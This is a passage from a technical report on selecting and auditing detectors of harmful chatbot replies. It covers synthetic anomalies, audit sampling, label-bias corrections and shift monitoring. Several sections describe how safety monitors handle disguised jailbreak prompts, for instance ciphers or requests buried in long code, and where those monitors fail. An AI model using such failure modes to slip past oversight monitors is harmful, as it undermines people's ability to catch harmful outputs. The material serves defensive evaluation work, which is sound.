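The company can combine several good detectors instead of picking one. It can put their scores on a common scale, for example by ranking each output among harmless ones, then average the scores and set a new threshold for the average.

A majority vote is a simpler example of why this can help. Suppose three detectors each catch 60% of anomalies and flag 0.1% of harmless outputs, and their errors are independent. A majority vote catches 65% of anomalies and flags only about 0.0003% of harmless outputs. To catch more anomalies, the company could then loosen each detector's threshold until it flags 1.8% of harmless outputs, and the vote would still flag only 0.1%. In practice, the gain is smaller because several detectors tend to flag the same odd but harmless outputs.

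In *Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimization for Ensemble Learning*, Lévesque, Gagné and Sabourin (2016) built a group of classifiers by tuning one member at a time while taking account of the others. The group did better than both the best single classifier and a group assembled after an ordinary search by repeatedly adding whichever classifier helped most. How the company picks the members therefore matters, and picking them by their scores on ten anomalies is another search that can overfit. The company can avoid that by choosing a few methods in advance and weighting them equally.

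Averaging can also do harm. If only one of three detectors recognises disguised attacks, a majority vote misses every disguised attack that the other two miss. Flagging an output when any of the three flags it would keep that detector's catches, but each threshold would have to be stricter to hold down the total false positive rate. Averaging five seeds of the same probe gives little protection. Every added detector also has to run on a million replies a day, which takes little compute for probes that read the same activations but a lot for prompted judges.

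### Which remedies help against biased labels?

Shrinkage, repeated cross-validation, extra seeds, reshuffling, early stopping, the one-standard-error rule, Thresholdout and the Ladder address noise but not bias. Even if they worked perfectly, the company would choose the detector that is truly best on the kind of anomaly it has labelled. When 90% of the labelled anomalies are overt, that detector is G, although H is better in use. Random nested cross-validation doesn't correct the bias either, because the data it sets aside are biased in the same way as the rest. A shortlist helps against bias only if the engineers draw it up from experience with other kinds of harm.

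Holding out families guards against some bias. It penalises detectors that recognise only the ideas they trained on, and scoring each family separately stops the largest one from dominating the result. Choosing the detector that does best on its worst family goes further, since it would pick H over G whatever the mix of labels, if there were enough subtle examples to measure. But if every family in the collection is overt, even the worst family is easy to detect. Averaging different methods gives weaker protection. One method may catch what another misses, but the company can't tell how much it gains without labels for the harm in question.

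## Can a detector be chosen with synthetic anomalies, or with none?

A company without labels for some kind of harm can make artificial examples, rely on what worked for other detection tasks, or compare detectors by their scores alone. All of these take effort, so they should at least beat both keeping the default settings and picking a candidate at random, which take none.

### Synthetic images

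Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, propose a method called Selection With Synthetic Anomalies (SWSA), which needs only a small set of normal images:

1. Split the normal images at random into two parts.
2. Turn the images in one part into anomalies.
3. Mix these anomalies with the untouched images from the other part.
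4. Score every candidate on the mixture and pick the one with the highest AUROC.

The synthetic anomalies came from two methods. CutPaste copies a patch of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image. The other method uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images, to blend the content of one normal image with the style of another. It made 100 pictures of birds that look slightly wrong from 20 photographs of one species.

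The candidates were ten image networks, each used as a detector by measuring how far a new image lies from its nearest normal neighbours. In each of the 329 tasks, the normal class was one bird species, flower species or industrial product, and the anomalies were all the other species or all the product's defects. The table shows the number of tasks in which each selection method picked the network that was actually best at detecting the anomalies.

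| | Birds (200 tasks) | Flowers (102 tasks) | Industrial products (27 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick, on average | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Always the largest network | 32 | 49 | 5 |
| SWSA with CutPaste | 62 | 37 | 3 |
| SWSA with diffusion | 109 | 62 | 2 |
| SWSA with unrelated photographs | 59 | 57 | 5 |

On birds, diffusion found the best network in more than half of the tasks, but this gained little because most of the networks were nearly perfect. The networks chosen with diffusion averaged an AUROC of 0.988, against 0.982 for the largest network. The choice mattered more when the only anomalies were the species hardest to tell apart from the normal one. In this harder test, diffusion raised the AUROC from 0.653 to 0.737, about halfway to the best network's 0.826. The largest network was a poor default here, as it was the best in only 11 of the 200 tasks, fewer than a random pick would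 get.

On industrial products, SWSA never picked the best network more often than the default did. On one of the two product collections, the networks it picked were worse on average, scoring 0.706 with diffusion and 0.717 with CutPaste, against 0.733 for the largest network. On the other, the networks it picked with CutPaste were slightly better, at 0.772 against 0.765. Fung and colleagues claim in a caption that SWSA beat the baselines in all settings, but their results contradict this. The researchers suggest that real defects, such as a bent pin on a chip, change so little of the image that the networks hardly distinguish them from normal variation.

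The unrelated photographs were too easy to serve as artificial anomalies. Nearly every network had an AUROC close to 1 on them, so the order of the networks' average scores had almost no correlation with their true order. On birds, the order was right for 42 of the 45 pairs of networks with diffusion, but for only 31 with CutPaste and the hardest species.

SWSA can also choose prompts, which is closer to what a company does with a language-model judge. Fung and colleagues compared ten prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On bird images, SWSA with diffusion picked the best prompt in 64 of 200 tasks, and the default prompt was never the best. But the average AUROC rose only from 0.971 to 0.973, because the prompts differed little.

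### Synthetic faults in car sounds

Kunte, Cornelis and colleagues (2025) got a much better result in *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection*. Their detectors use sound to find faults inside electric cars at the end of the production line. The candidates were 28 autoencoders of different sizes, trained only on healthy sounds.

To choose between them, the engineers altered spectrograms, images that show how loud each frequency is as the motor speeds up. They added loudness along a line at one motor speed, at one frequency, or at a frequency that stays a fixed multiple of the motor's speed. These alterations are based on what engineers know about car noise but don't copy any particular fault.

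| How the autoencoder was chosen | AUROC on five kinds of fault |
|---|---|
| Best fit to healthy sounds | 0.53 |
| Random pick, on average | 0.74 |
| Engineered anomalies | 0.88 |
| Labelled test faults | 0.88 |

The engineered anomalies and the labelled faults led to the same choice of autoencoder. With half or twice as many training sounds, the autoencoder chosen using engineered anomalies was within 0.01 of the best. Choosing the autoencoder that rebuilt healthy sounds most accurately was worse than picking one at random, presumably because that autoencoder also rebuilt faulty sounds well. Škvára and colleagues chose neural networks in a similar way when they had no anomalies.

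In some cases, varied engineered anomalies were also a better guide for choosing a detector than real labelled faults of a single kind. With 200 training sounds, the detector chosen using faults from an unbalanced rotating part had an AUROC of 0.75 on wind noise. Picking a detector at random gave 0.85 on average, and the detector chosen using engineered anomalies reached 1.00.

However, the test faults were artificial too. Kunte and colleagues built them from recordings of a real car, and expert listeners judged them realistic, but the study included no car with a real fault. Several of the test faults add tones at multiples of the motor's speed, as does one of the three alterations, and this similarity may explain part of the success. The study also had no default setting to compare against, and no choice could help much with one of the faults, on which even the chosen autoencoder had an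 AUROC of 0.60.

### Synthetic text at Anthropic

For a chatbot company, the closest example is *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. They built monitors that need little extra computation to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. Some were linear probes, and others were copies of the chatbot's language model with only the last layer or last few layers retrained, so they could reuse most of the computation the chatbot had already done.

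They trained these monitors on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Claude models wrote all the prompts, following a list of permitted and forbidden content, and a program then disguised many of them with jailbreak templates, ciphers or other languages. Retraining a single layer worked about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the size of the full model, and a good linear probe matched a classifier 2% of the full model's size.

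The study also shows that ranking the monitors by log loss on fresh prompts from the synthetic training data would have underrated some of the best ones. The partly retrained models had about the same loss as much smaller classifiers, which did far worse on the test data. Cunningham and colleagues think that the larger underlying model helped the partly retrained models generalise to unfamiliar prompts. The rankings may also differ partly because the test measured recall at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% rather than log loss.

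The test data had about 6,500 harmful prompts from two sources. Around 4,000 came from a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, disguised using both methods from the monitors' training data and new ones. These prompts are better evidence of how the monitors handle new disguises than of how they handle new questions. The other 2,500 were prompts that red-teamers had used to get harmful answers from an earlier system. A classifier labeled the answers as harmful or not, so the data leaves out prompts whose harmful answers it failed to flag.

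This is enough to compare the monitors on a fixed collection of attacks, but not to rank them against people trying to evade them, because the red-teamers had no access to these monitors and were attacking different models. Cunningham and colleagues say that the monitors need to be tested against such evasion before deployment. Many of their harmless test prompts look harmful, so the false positive rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary traffic.

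### Another biased sample

The main objection to synthetic anomalies is that they replace one biased sample with another. A detector's expected score is still a weighted average of its recall on each kind of harm, but the generated examples now determine both the weights and the recalls.

The company controls how much weight each kind of harm gets, which is an advantage over labels from complaints. If it believes that 80% of the harm is subtle, it can ask for 80% subtle examples. But any kind of harm that nobody thought to request gets zero weight, and a detector's recall on generated examples can differ from its recall on real ones of the same kind.

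Such a difference in recall can reverse a ranking even when the mix is exactly right. Suppose the generator writes subtle harm in a recognisable style. Detector G has learned to recognise this style and catches 70% of the synthetic examples, but only 20% of real subtle harm. Detector H catches 60% of both.

| | Recall on overt | Recall on generated subtle | Synthetic score | Recall in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
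| Detector G | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Detector H | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Generating more examples would only make the company more certain of G. This risk is greatest when a detector was trained on text from the same generator, as Anthropic's monitors were. A language model may also refuse to write the worst material, or write a tamer version of it.

Fung and colleagues looked for a guarantee against such reversals. An existing theorem limits how much the comparison between two classifiers can change, given the distance between the synthetic and the real data. In the four examples they checked, the distance was too large for the limit to be useful. Measuring that distance also requires real anomalies, which the company was trying to do without.

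So synthetic anomalies are best compared with the labels the company could get. The rule for easy labels also applies here. Under the same assumptions, unlimited synthetic anomalies select better than ten real ones if the candidates' recalls on the two have a correlation above about 0.54. The correlation would have to exceed 0.90 for them to select better than 100 real ones. In the car study, the correlation between the AUROCs was 0.95, but some of the 28 autoencoders were barely better than chance, which inflates the correlation.

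### Ruling out detectors that fail on simple cases

Synthetic anomalies are more reliable for rejecting detectors than for ranking them. A detector that misses plain requests for dangerous instructions is unlikely to do better on disguised ones, but it may still miss every disguised request even if it catches all the plain ones.

Suppose the company writes 100 varied but simple harmful outputs and rejects any detector that catches fewer than 80. If the outcomes are independent, a detector that catches 90% of such outputs has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and one that catches 60% will almost never pass. The company can then use its ten real labels to choose among the remaining detectors. People should first check that the examples are harmful, or the test will reject detectors for correctly ignoring harmless text.

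Such a test can also expose weaknesses that the real labels don't cover. For example, a developer with ten short attacks could have placed the same requests inside long stretches of ordinary code and discovered that the attention probe for Gemini misses most long attacks. The test only requires that a good detector should catch the artificial attacks, which don't have to be as common as real ones.

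### Experience from other datasets

A company that has built detectors before can use results from its earlier projects, most simply by reusing the settings that did best on average. MetaOD, a method that Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu published in 2021, adapts the choice to the new dataset. It describes each dataset by summary features, such as the number of items and how skewed the measurements are. It then uses each candidate detector's results on similar labelled datasets to predict which detector will do best on the new data, without running any of them on that data.

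Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2024), in *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks*, developed this idea further in a system called HyPer, which chooses settings for a neural network such as an autoencoder:

1. On each past dataset, try many settings and use the labels to record the AUROC of each.
2. Train a program to predict that AUROC from the settings, a numerical summary of the dataset and the pattern of the detector's scores.
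3. On the new dataset, which has no labels, search for the settings with the highest predicted AUROC.

Training an autoencoder for every combination of settings would take too long. HyPer instead uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network, to produce approximate autoencoders for many similar settings. It would be hard for one hypernetwork to cover every setting, so HyPer alternates between retraining it on settings close to the current choice and moving to the most promising of those settings.

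Ding and colleagues tested it on 35 tables of measurements. In each round, it learned from 28 tables and chose settings for the other seven. They ranked each choice by AUROC among the possible settings, with ranks running from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Average rank | Minutes per new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.60 | 0 |
| Random pick | 0.56 | 0 |
| Best settings on past datasets | 0.47 | 0 |
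| MetaOD | 0.39 | 1 |
| HyPer | 0.30 | 14 |

HyPer did significantly better than every alternative. Its median rank was 0.13, so typically only about 13% of the possible settings were better than its choice, but some much worse choices raised its average rank to 0.30. The default settings of a popular software library did no better than random settings. Reusing the settings that had worked best before did clearly better than both, and it needs no new software.

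These methods work less well when the new task is unlike the old ones. After training on some handwritten digits, HyPer beat a random pick on all eight tasks with other digits and raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. When Ding and colleagues applied the same digit-trained HyPer to five tasks with pictures of clothes, it did worse than a random pick on three of them, and the average gain was only 0.003.

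They found a similar pattern among the tables. The five datasets where HyPer fell furthest behind the best alternative, by 0.03 to 0.14 in AUROC, were less similar than average to the past datasets. They didn't report how HyPer did on other datasets with low similarity, so we can't tell from these five how reliably low similarity predicts poor performance.

For the chatbot company, past experience might mean detectors for spam, insults or fraud, which are common enough to label properly. How well that experience carries over to rarer harms is an open question. If the labels in every earlier project were also biased, covering only overt examples, the program would learn to predict recall on overt harm and would again rank G above H. It is probably safest to use past results only to shortlist a few methods.

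### Measures computed from scores alone

With no labels and no past datasets, the company can still compare detectors using measures computed from their scores. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven groups of such measures on 39 datasets. The candidate detectors were 297 versions of eight detection methods, and the main metric was average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall.

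Some of the measures judge each detector separately. One group favors a detector whose highest scores form a cluster well separated from the rest, so a detector that gave every item a 0 or a 1 at random would look excellent. Ma and colleagues formed the two clusters using the true number of anomalies, which a company wouldn't know. A more elaborate measure checks whether the items with high scores are also easy to separate from the others in the original data. It took more than 16 days on the largest dataset.

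Choosing a detector with any of these measures was not significantly better than picking one at random. All but the elaborate measure also did significantly worse than an isolation forest with random settings. This quick method, the strongest of the eight overall, looks for items that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest.

Measures of agreement did better. If *B*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between the rankings that detectors *i* and *j* produce, the agreement score of detector *i* among *N* candidates is

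*A*(*i*) = Σ *B*(*i*, *j*) / (*N* − 1), summed over all *j* other than *i*.

The company would pick the detector with the highest score. This assumes that good detectors resemble each other because they all come close to the truth, while bad ones fail in different ways. Choosing by agreement was significantly better than a random pick, but not significantly different from the isolation forest. The best version had an average precision of 0.40, the same as the isolation forest, against 0.34 for a random pick. Ma and colleagues point out that there is no reason to train 297 detectors to do as well as one quick one. Better choices existed, since another method beat the isolation forest on 28 of the 39 datasets.

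Even this modest success may depend on the mix of candidates. Isolation forests made up 81 of the 297 candidates, so they had many similar models to agree with, and they also happened to perform well. When Ding and colleagues chose among autoencoders by agreement, the average rank was 0.56, no better than a random pick, and each dataset took over three and a half hours.

Choosing by agreement can just as easily favour a shared mistake. Suppose the company has 70 variants of one judge prompt, all of which miss disguised attacks, and 30 probes that catch them. If similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.5 between the groups, each judge has an agreement score of 0.78 and each probe 0.62, so the company picks a judge. If it had tried 70 probes and 30 prompts, it would have picked a probe. The score mostly depends on which kind of detector the engineers tried more often. And when only one reply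 in 10,000 is harmful, similarity across all traffic mainly reflects how the detectors rank harmless text.

Disagreement between detectors is more useful, if the company can have people review some replies. To find out which of two detectors has the higher recall, reviewers need to read only the replies that one flags and the other doesn't. If G and H err independently within each kind of harm, H would catch about 39 harmful replies a day that G misses, and G about 9 that H misses. At a false positive rate of 0.001, reviewers would have to read at most about 2,050 replies to find this difference. One day's traffic would then be enough to reject G, provided that the reviewers can recognise subtle harm.

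## How can a detector's miss rate be estimated when the labels are biased?

Reviewers who read the replies on which two detectors disagree can establish which one catches more, but not how much harm both of them miss. Reading only the flagged replies reveals even less. Suppose the company runs its chosen detector for a day. It flags 1,000 of 1,000,000 replies, and reviewers find that 90 of those are harmful. The company now knows the detector's precision, 9%. But its recall is

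recall = 90 / (90 + missed harmful replies),

and the misses are somewhere among 999,000 replies that nobody has read. The company would see the same 1,000 flags whether the detector had missed ten harmful replies or 10,000.

### Reading a random sample of unflagged replies

The company can draw an audit sample, which here means unflagged replies picked at random for reviewers to read. Suppose they read 3,000 and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of all unflagged replies were harmful, the probability of finding none among *n* would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

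(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If reviewers find no harmful replies in a random sample of n replies that the detector didn't flag, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share of all unflagged replies is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a sample of 3,000, the bound is 0.1%, or about 1,000 missed replies a day if a million go unflagged. If the detector correctly flags 90 harmful replies a day, its recall could therefore be as low as 90/1,090, or 8%.

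To show that recall is at least 50%, reviewers would have to read about 33,000 unflagged replies without finding a harmful one. For 80%, they would have to read about 133,000. A good detector could easily fail the 80% test. If it missed only ten harmful replies that day, a sample of 133,000 would include at least one of them 76% of the time.

The company can get tighter bounds by pooling its daily audits. At 3,000 replies a day, a month's audits cover 90,000. If none of these replies is harmful, the upper bound is 33 misses a day and the lower bound on recall is 73%. If one is harmful, the lower bound on recall is 63%. But these figures describe an average over the month, and a new kind of attack in the last week would hardly affect them.

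Reviewers' mistakes matter more here than in most labelling work. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless reply in 1,000 harmful, an audit of 3,000 replies will count about three harmless ones as misses, which scale up to 1,000 a day. A second reviewer should therefore check every reply that the first one calls harmful. The audit will still leave out subtle harm that the first reviewer overlooked.

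### Directing the audit with a second detector

Most of those 3,000 replies were obviously harmless. The company can use its reviewers' time better by ranking the unflagged replies with a second detector and reading more of the suspicious ones. Suppose the reviewers again read 3,000 replies, divided as follows:

| Unflagged replies | Number | Read | Found harmful | Misses each find stands for | Estimated misses |
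|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 10,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| All others | 989,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 989 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 90/110, or 82%.

The calculation in the last two columns is an example of inverse-probability estimation, which Horvitz and Thompson introduced in 1952. Let *a*(*i*) be the probability that reviewers read reply *i*, and let *y*(*i*) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then

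estimated misses = Σ *y*(*i*)/*a*(*i*), summed over the replies that reviewers read.

A harmful reply adds 1/*a*(*i*) to the sum with probability *a*(*i*), and otherwise adds nothing. On average it adds *a*(*i*) × 1/*a*(*i*) = 1, so on average the sum equals the true number of misses. This holds even if the second detector is poor, as long as the company knows every probability and none of them is zero. If reviewers read only suspicious replies, the estimate leaves out every harmful reply that didn't look suspicious.

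The lower bound on recall is much lower than 82%. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 989,000 other replies, or about 2,970, could be harmful. Adding the estimated 20 misses and the 90 harmful replies caught gives a total of 3,080, so the bound is 90/3,080, or about 3%. Allowing for chance in the estimate of 20 would lower it slightly. The purely random audit gave a higher bound of 8% for the same amount of reading, because it sampled three times as many replies from this large group.

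The gap between 82% and 3% is almost entirely due to harm that neither detector flags. The 82% estimate assumes the 989,000 replies contain no harm because reviewers found none in the 1,000 they checked. If 100 of the 989,000 were harmful, recall would be 43%, and the reviewers would still find none 90% of the time. Finding one would add 989 misses to the estimate and lower estimated recall to 8%. Capture-recapture can't close the gap either, because two detectors tend to miss the same replies.

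The usual standard error would hide the problem. If the company selects each reply for review independently, a harmful reply the detector missed contributes 1/*a*(*i*) − 1 to the variance. This is 4 for a suspicious reply and 988 for any other, so one harmful reply in the large group adds over twelve times as much variance as twenty suspicious ones. But the company can estimate the variance only from the misses reviewers found. The four they found give a standard error of 9 misses and a 95% interval for recall of about 71% to 97%. The large group contributes nothing to that interval because reviewers found no misses there, just as a detector that catches ten of ten anomalies appears to have a standard error of zero.

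The best way to divide the reading depends on where the company thinks the misses are. The standard error is smallest when each group's share of the reading is proportional to its size times the square root of its harm rate. If there were 20 misses among the suspicious replies and 10 among the other replies, 88% of the reading should go to the other replies. Even then, the standard error would be about 65 misses, compared with 100 for the division in the table. The directed audit is still worth doing, partly because it supplies four real examples of harm that the detector missed.

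### When people checked items for their own reasons

Medical researchers have the same difficulty because doctors rarely order a biopsy or surgery for a patient whose test was negative. A study that counts only patients with a confirmed diagnosis therefore overestimates the test's recall, an error called verification bias. In the directed audit, the detector had flagged 90 of the 94 harmful replies that reviewers read, so its recall would appear to be 96%.

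Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It sorts all items into groups by test result and by anything else on record that influenced who was checked. If group *g* has *N*(*g*) items, and a share *h*(*g*) of the checked ones are harmful, then

recall = Σ *N*(*g*)*h*(*g*) over the flagged groups / Σ *N*(*g*)*h*(*g*) over all groups.

With the flagged replies, the suspicious ones and all the others as three groups, this again gives a recall of 82%. If the company had not recorded which replies were suspicious, the estimate would be far too low. The company would then scale up the 4 harmful replies that reviewers found among 3,000 unflagged ones to 1,332 misses, and estimate recall at 6%.

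The correction assumes that, within each group, checked replies are as likely to be harmful as unchecked ones. It doesn't require the company to have chosen them by a known random rule. Checking replies because users complained about them violates this assumption. Suppose staff read 500 of the 10,000 suspicious replies because of complaints and found ten harmful ones. The formula would estimate 200 misses in that group, but there might be only 20 if users had complained about half of the harmful replies. Past incident reports therefore can't replace an audit sample, although they can supply examples of harmful replies.

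### Reweighting the labels by kind

If the company knows the mix of harm in use, it can reweight its labelled anomalies to match. An anomaly of kind *k* gets the weight *p*(*k*)/*q*(*k*), the kind's share in use divided by its share among the labels, and

estimated recall = Σ weights of the labelled anomalies that the detector catches / Σ all weights.

Detector G, for example, catches 98% of overt harm and 20% of subtle harm. Of the 100 labels, 90 are overt and 10 are subtle, but the true shares of harmful events are 20% and 80%. Dividing each true share by the share of labels gives a weight of 0.22 for each overt label and 8 for each subtle one. Weighting lowers the estimated recall from 90% to the correct 36%, but the standard error is 10 percentage points because the ten subtle labels carry 80% of the weight. The effective sample size is 16 by a common measure, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² for weights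 *w*.

The method assumes that every kind of anomaly has some labelled examples and that these are typical of their kind. The company also needs to know the proportion of each kind in actual use. It can't read this directly from the flagged replies, because G catches a much larger share of overt harmful replies than subtle ones. On an average day, G would catch about 20 overt and 16 subtle harmful replies. Dividing each count by G's recall on that kind gives the true totals, 20/0.98 ≈ 20 and 16/0.20 = 80. But the recall of 0.20 is based on G catching two of ten subtle replies. If G had caught one, the estimate would be 160 subtle replies, and if it had caught three, the estimate would be 53. G's estimated overall recall could therefore be anywhere between 20% and 49%.

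An alternative to sorting anomalies into kinds is to train a classifier to distinguish the labelled items from current traffic and convert its output into weights. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried a version of this to correct the prediction sets of four safety classifiers after the traffic had changed. A prediction set lists the labels a classifier considers plausible for an item. For three of the four, the old and new data were so easy to tell apart that every weight fell to the minimum allowed. The weights were then all equal, so they had no effect, and no error message appeared. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers helped. For Llama Guard, the share of items whose true label was in the prediction set rose from 56% to 89%, though Leong measured this improvement on only one of the five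 kinds of change in the study.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

The company has some replies that it knows are harmful and a great many whose status it doesn't know. Methods for such data estimate how many of the unlabelled items are harmful, and Bekker and Davis surveyed them in 2020. The simplest assumption is that every harmful reply has the same probability *c* of being labelled. For a reply *x*,

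P(labelled | *x*) = *c* · P(harmful | *x*).

The company can train a classifier to predict which replies have labels. Every labelled reply is harmful, so the classifier's average output on labelled replies it wasn't trained on estimates *c*, the fraction of harmful replies that have labels. If the company labelled ten replies from one day and *c* is 0.1, there were 10/0.1 = 100 harmful replies that day. Dividing the number of harmful replies the detector caught that day by 100 gives its recall.

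This assumption removes the problem the company is trying to solve. If all harmful replies are equally likely to be labelled, the labelled ones are a random sample of them, so the recall measured on that sample is already unbiased.

When the assumption is false, the estimate can be far off. Suppose there are 20 overt and 80 subtle harmful replies, and the company has labelled nine of the overt ones and one of the subtle ones. The probability of a label is then 0.45 for overt harm and 0.0125 for subtle harm. Even an ideal classifier's output would average 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.0125 = 0.41 on the labelled replies, which implies only about 25 harmful replies instead of 100. The company might notice the error here, because G alone catches 36.

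A weaker assumption lets a harmful reply's probability of being labelled depend on its features. Weighting each labelled reply by the inverse of that probability gives 9/0.45 + 1/0.0125 = 100, the correct total. But the probabilities can't be estimated from the existing data alone. One labelled reply out of 80 subtle harmful ones looks the same as one out of four, unless somebody can recognise the unlabelled ones as harmful. Estimating the probabilities therefore requires either outside knowledge of how the labels arose or an audit sample.

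### Correcting an automatic labeller

A language model prompted as a judge can label far more replies than people can, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to estimate and remove the labeller's average error. Let *f* be the automatic label and *y* the human one. For the share of harmful replies, the estimate is

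η · (average *f* on replies without human labels) + average of (*y* − η*f*) on replies with them.

The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the labeller. The two terms with η cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed η, however bad the labeller is. The only important assumption is that the human-labelled replies are a random sample of the same traffic.

The method can make the estimate much noisier when harm is rare. Suppose the detector missed ten harmful replies, and the automatic labeller marks 500 of the 999,000 unflagged replies as harmful, including eight of those ten. People read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged replies, so each one stands for 333. With η = 1, the estimate is 500 misses if the sample contains no marked replies, 167 if it contains one that turns out to be harmless, and −166 if it contains two that do. The standard error is about 400 misses,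 compared with 58 for an audit that ignores the labeller.

Choosing η to minimise the error avoids this, but the best value, 0.016, lowers the variance by only about 1%. A labeller that marked ten replies, eight of them correctly, would reduce the standard error from 58 to 35, which is still large compared with ten misses. The company would do better to have people read all 500 marked replies and a random sample of the rest, which is another directed audit. Prediction-powered inference is more useful where harm is common, for example in a large pool of red-team conversations that people have only partly labelled.

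### Monitoring for change

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference to check only whether a model's performance has become worse since it was last measured. The method measures the model's average error before deployment and then tracks it in use. It raises an alarm when the lower confidence bound on the average error since deployment exceeds the upper bound on the original error by more than a set tolerance. The lower bound stays valid however often one checks it, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm has a fixed limit. In most of the experiments that limit was 25%, which is rather high for a safety system.

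At each step, the monitor received one item with a true label and 15 without. In a question-answering test, Zhang and colleagues switched to harder questions after 200 steps, and the average error crossed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the true labels. In an image test where noise gradually increased, the error crossed the level at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels did so at about 800. A method without any true labels never raised one. In the question-answering test, better automatic labellers also brought the average alarm forward, from step 509 with the weakest to 450 with the strongest.

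The errors in these tests were frequent. If the company counted each missed harmful reply as an error, and ten in a million replies were misses, a monitor given one true label per step would encounter a miss about once in 100,000 steps. To track misses, the company would have to run the monitor on a stream where they are more common, such as replies that a second detector marks as suspicious. The result would apply only to that stream.

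Leong's monitor needs no labels after deployment. It compares a safety classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set from harmless prompts and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. It measures the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two sets' shares of scores below any given value. Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of change, with 20 random seeds and both window sizes, in 800 runs. Each run used 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks.

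In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. In the rest, it raised an alarm too early, on the unchanged stream, or both. With the smaller window, it detected the change after 40 prompts on average. The false alarm rate on unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. But for one classifier, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic came from several sources, as it would in practice.

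This is an easy test, because the traffic changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some of the traffic changed, the monitor needed a 20% share of changed prompts to detect the change in at least 80% of runs. Two methods that accumulate small deviations over time needed a 4% share, and took over 900 prompts to detect the change. The chatbot company's harmful replies make up 0.01% of traffic, so even if they became a hundred times as common, they would reach only 1%. The monitor also can't measure misses, because it tracks changes in scores and not whether the classifier is right. A missed reply has a low score by definition and may be indistinguishable from harmless text.

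### Reporting a range when the mix is unknown

Often the company will know a detector's recall on several kinds of harm but have only a rough idea of how common each kind is. It should then publish the recall for each kind, together with the lowest and highest overall recall across all the mixes it considers plausible. Suppose it has tested a detector on three kinds:

| Kind of harm | Recall | Plausible share | Share in the worst mix | Share in the best mix |
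|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 0.95 | 20% to 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Subtle | 0.70 | 30% to 60% | 50% | 35% |
| In code words | 0.20 | 5% to 30% | 30% | 5% |
| **Overall recall** | | | **0.60** | **0.83** |

In the worst mix, each kind gets at least its smallest plausible share, and these minimums add up to 55% here. As much of the remaining 45% as possible goes to the kind with the lowest recall, then to the next lowest, until none is left. For the best mix, the 45% is assigned in the opposite order, starting with the kind that has the highest recall.

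There may also be harm that nobody has labelled. If it makes up at most 10% of the total, and the detector could catch anywhere from none to all of it, the range widens to 54% to 84%. Sampling error widens the range much further. If each recall in the table came from only 20 labels, with 19, 14 and 4 catches, the ends of the exact 95% intervals would give a range of 40% to 93%. This range is cautious, because all three recalls are unlikely to be overestimated at once.

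The range of plausible shares is a judgement, and a company that wants a flattering figure can choose a narrow range. A company should set the range before it sees the results and explain where the range comes from. Cases found in audits are the best evidence, even when there are only a few.

As with confidence intervals, two detectors can differ even when their ranges overlap. If overt harm makes up between 10% and 90% of the total, G's recall lies between 0.28 and 0.90 and H's between 0.63 and 0.83. But the share of overt harm is the same for both detectors, and when they are compared at the same share, G leads by at most 0.08 and H by as much as 0.35.

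### Outputs too rare to sample

Some harmful outputs may be so rare that no feasible audit would contain one, but researchers have developed ways to estimate how often a language model produces them. Calculating a detector's miss rate would also require the probability that an output is harmful and the detector doesn't flag it. Dividing this by the probability that an output is harmful gives the miss rate.

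*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, extrapolates from the prompts most likely to produce a bad output. The researchers estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that one reply to it shows the behaviour in question, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). According to extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ often falls along a straight line as ψ increases among the highest scores. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

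Suppose the fitted line implies that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent goes from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75, and the method predicts the same factor for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then have an exponent of about −3.4, or a probability of about 0.0004.

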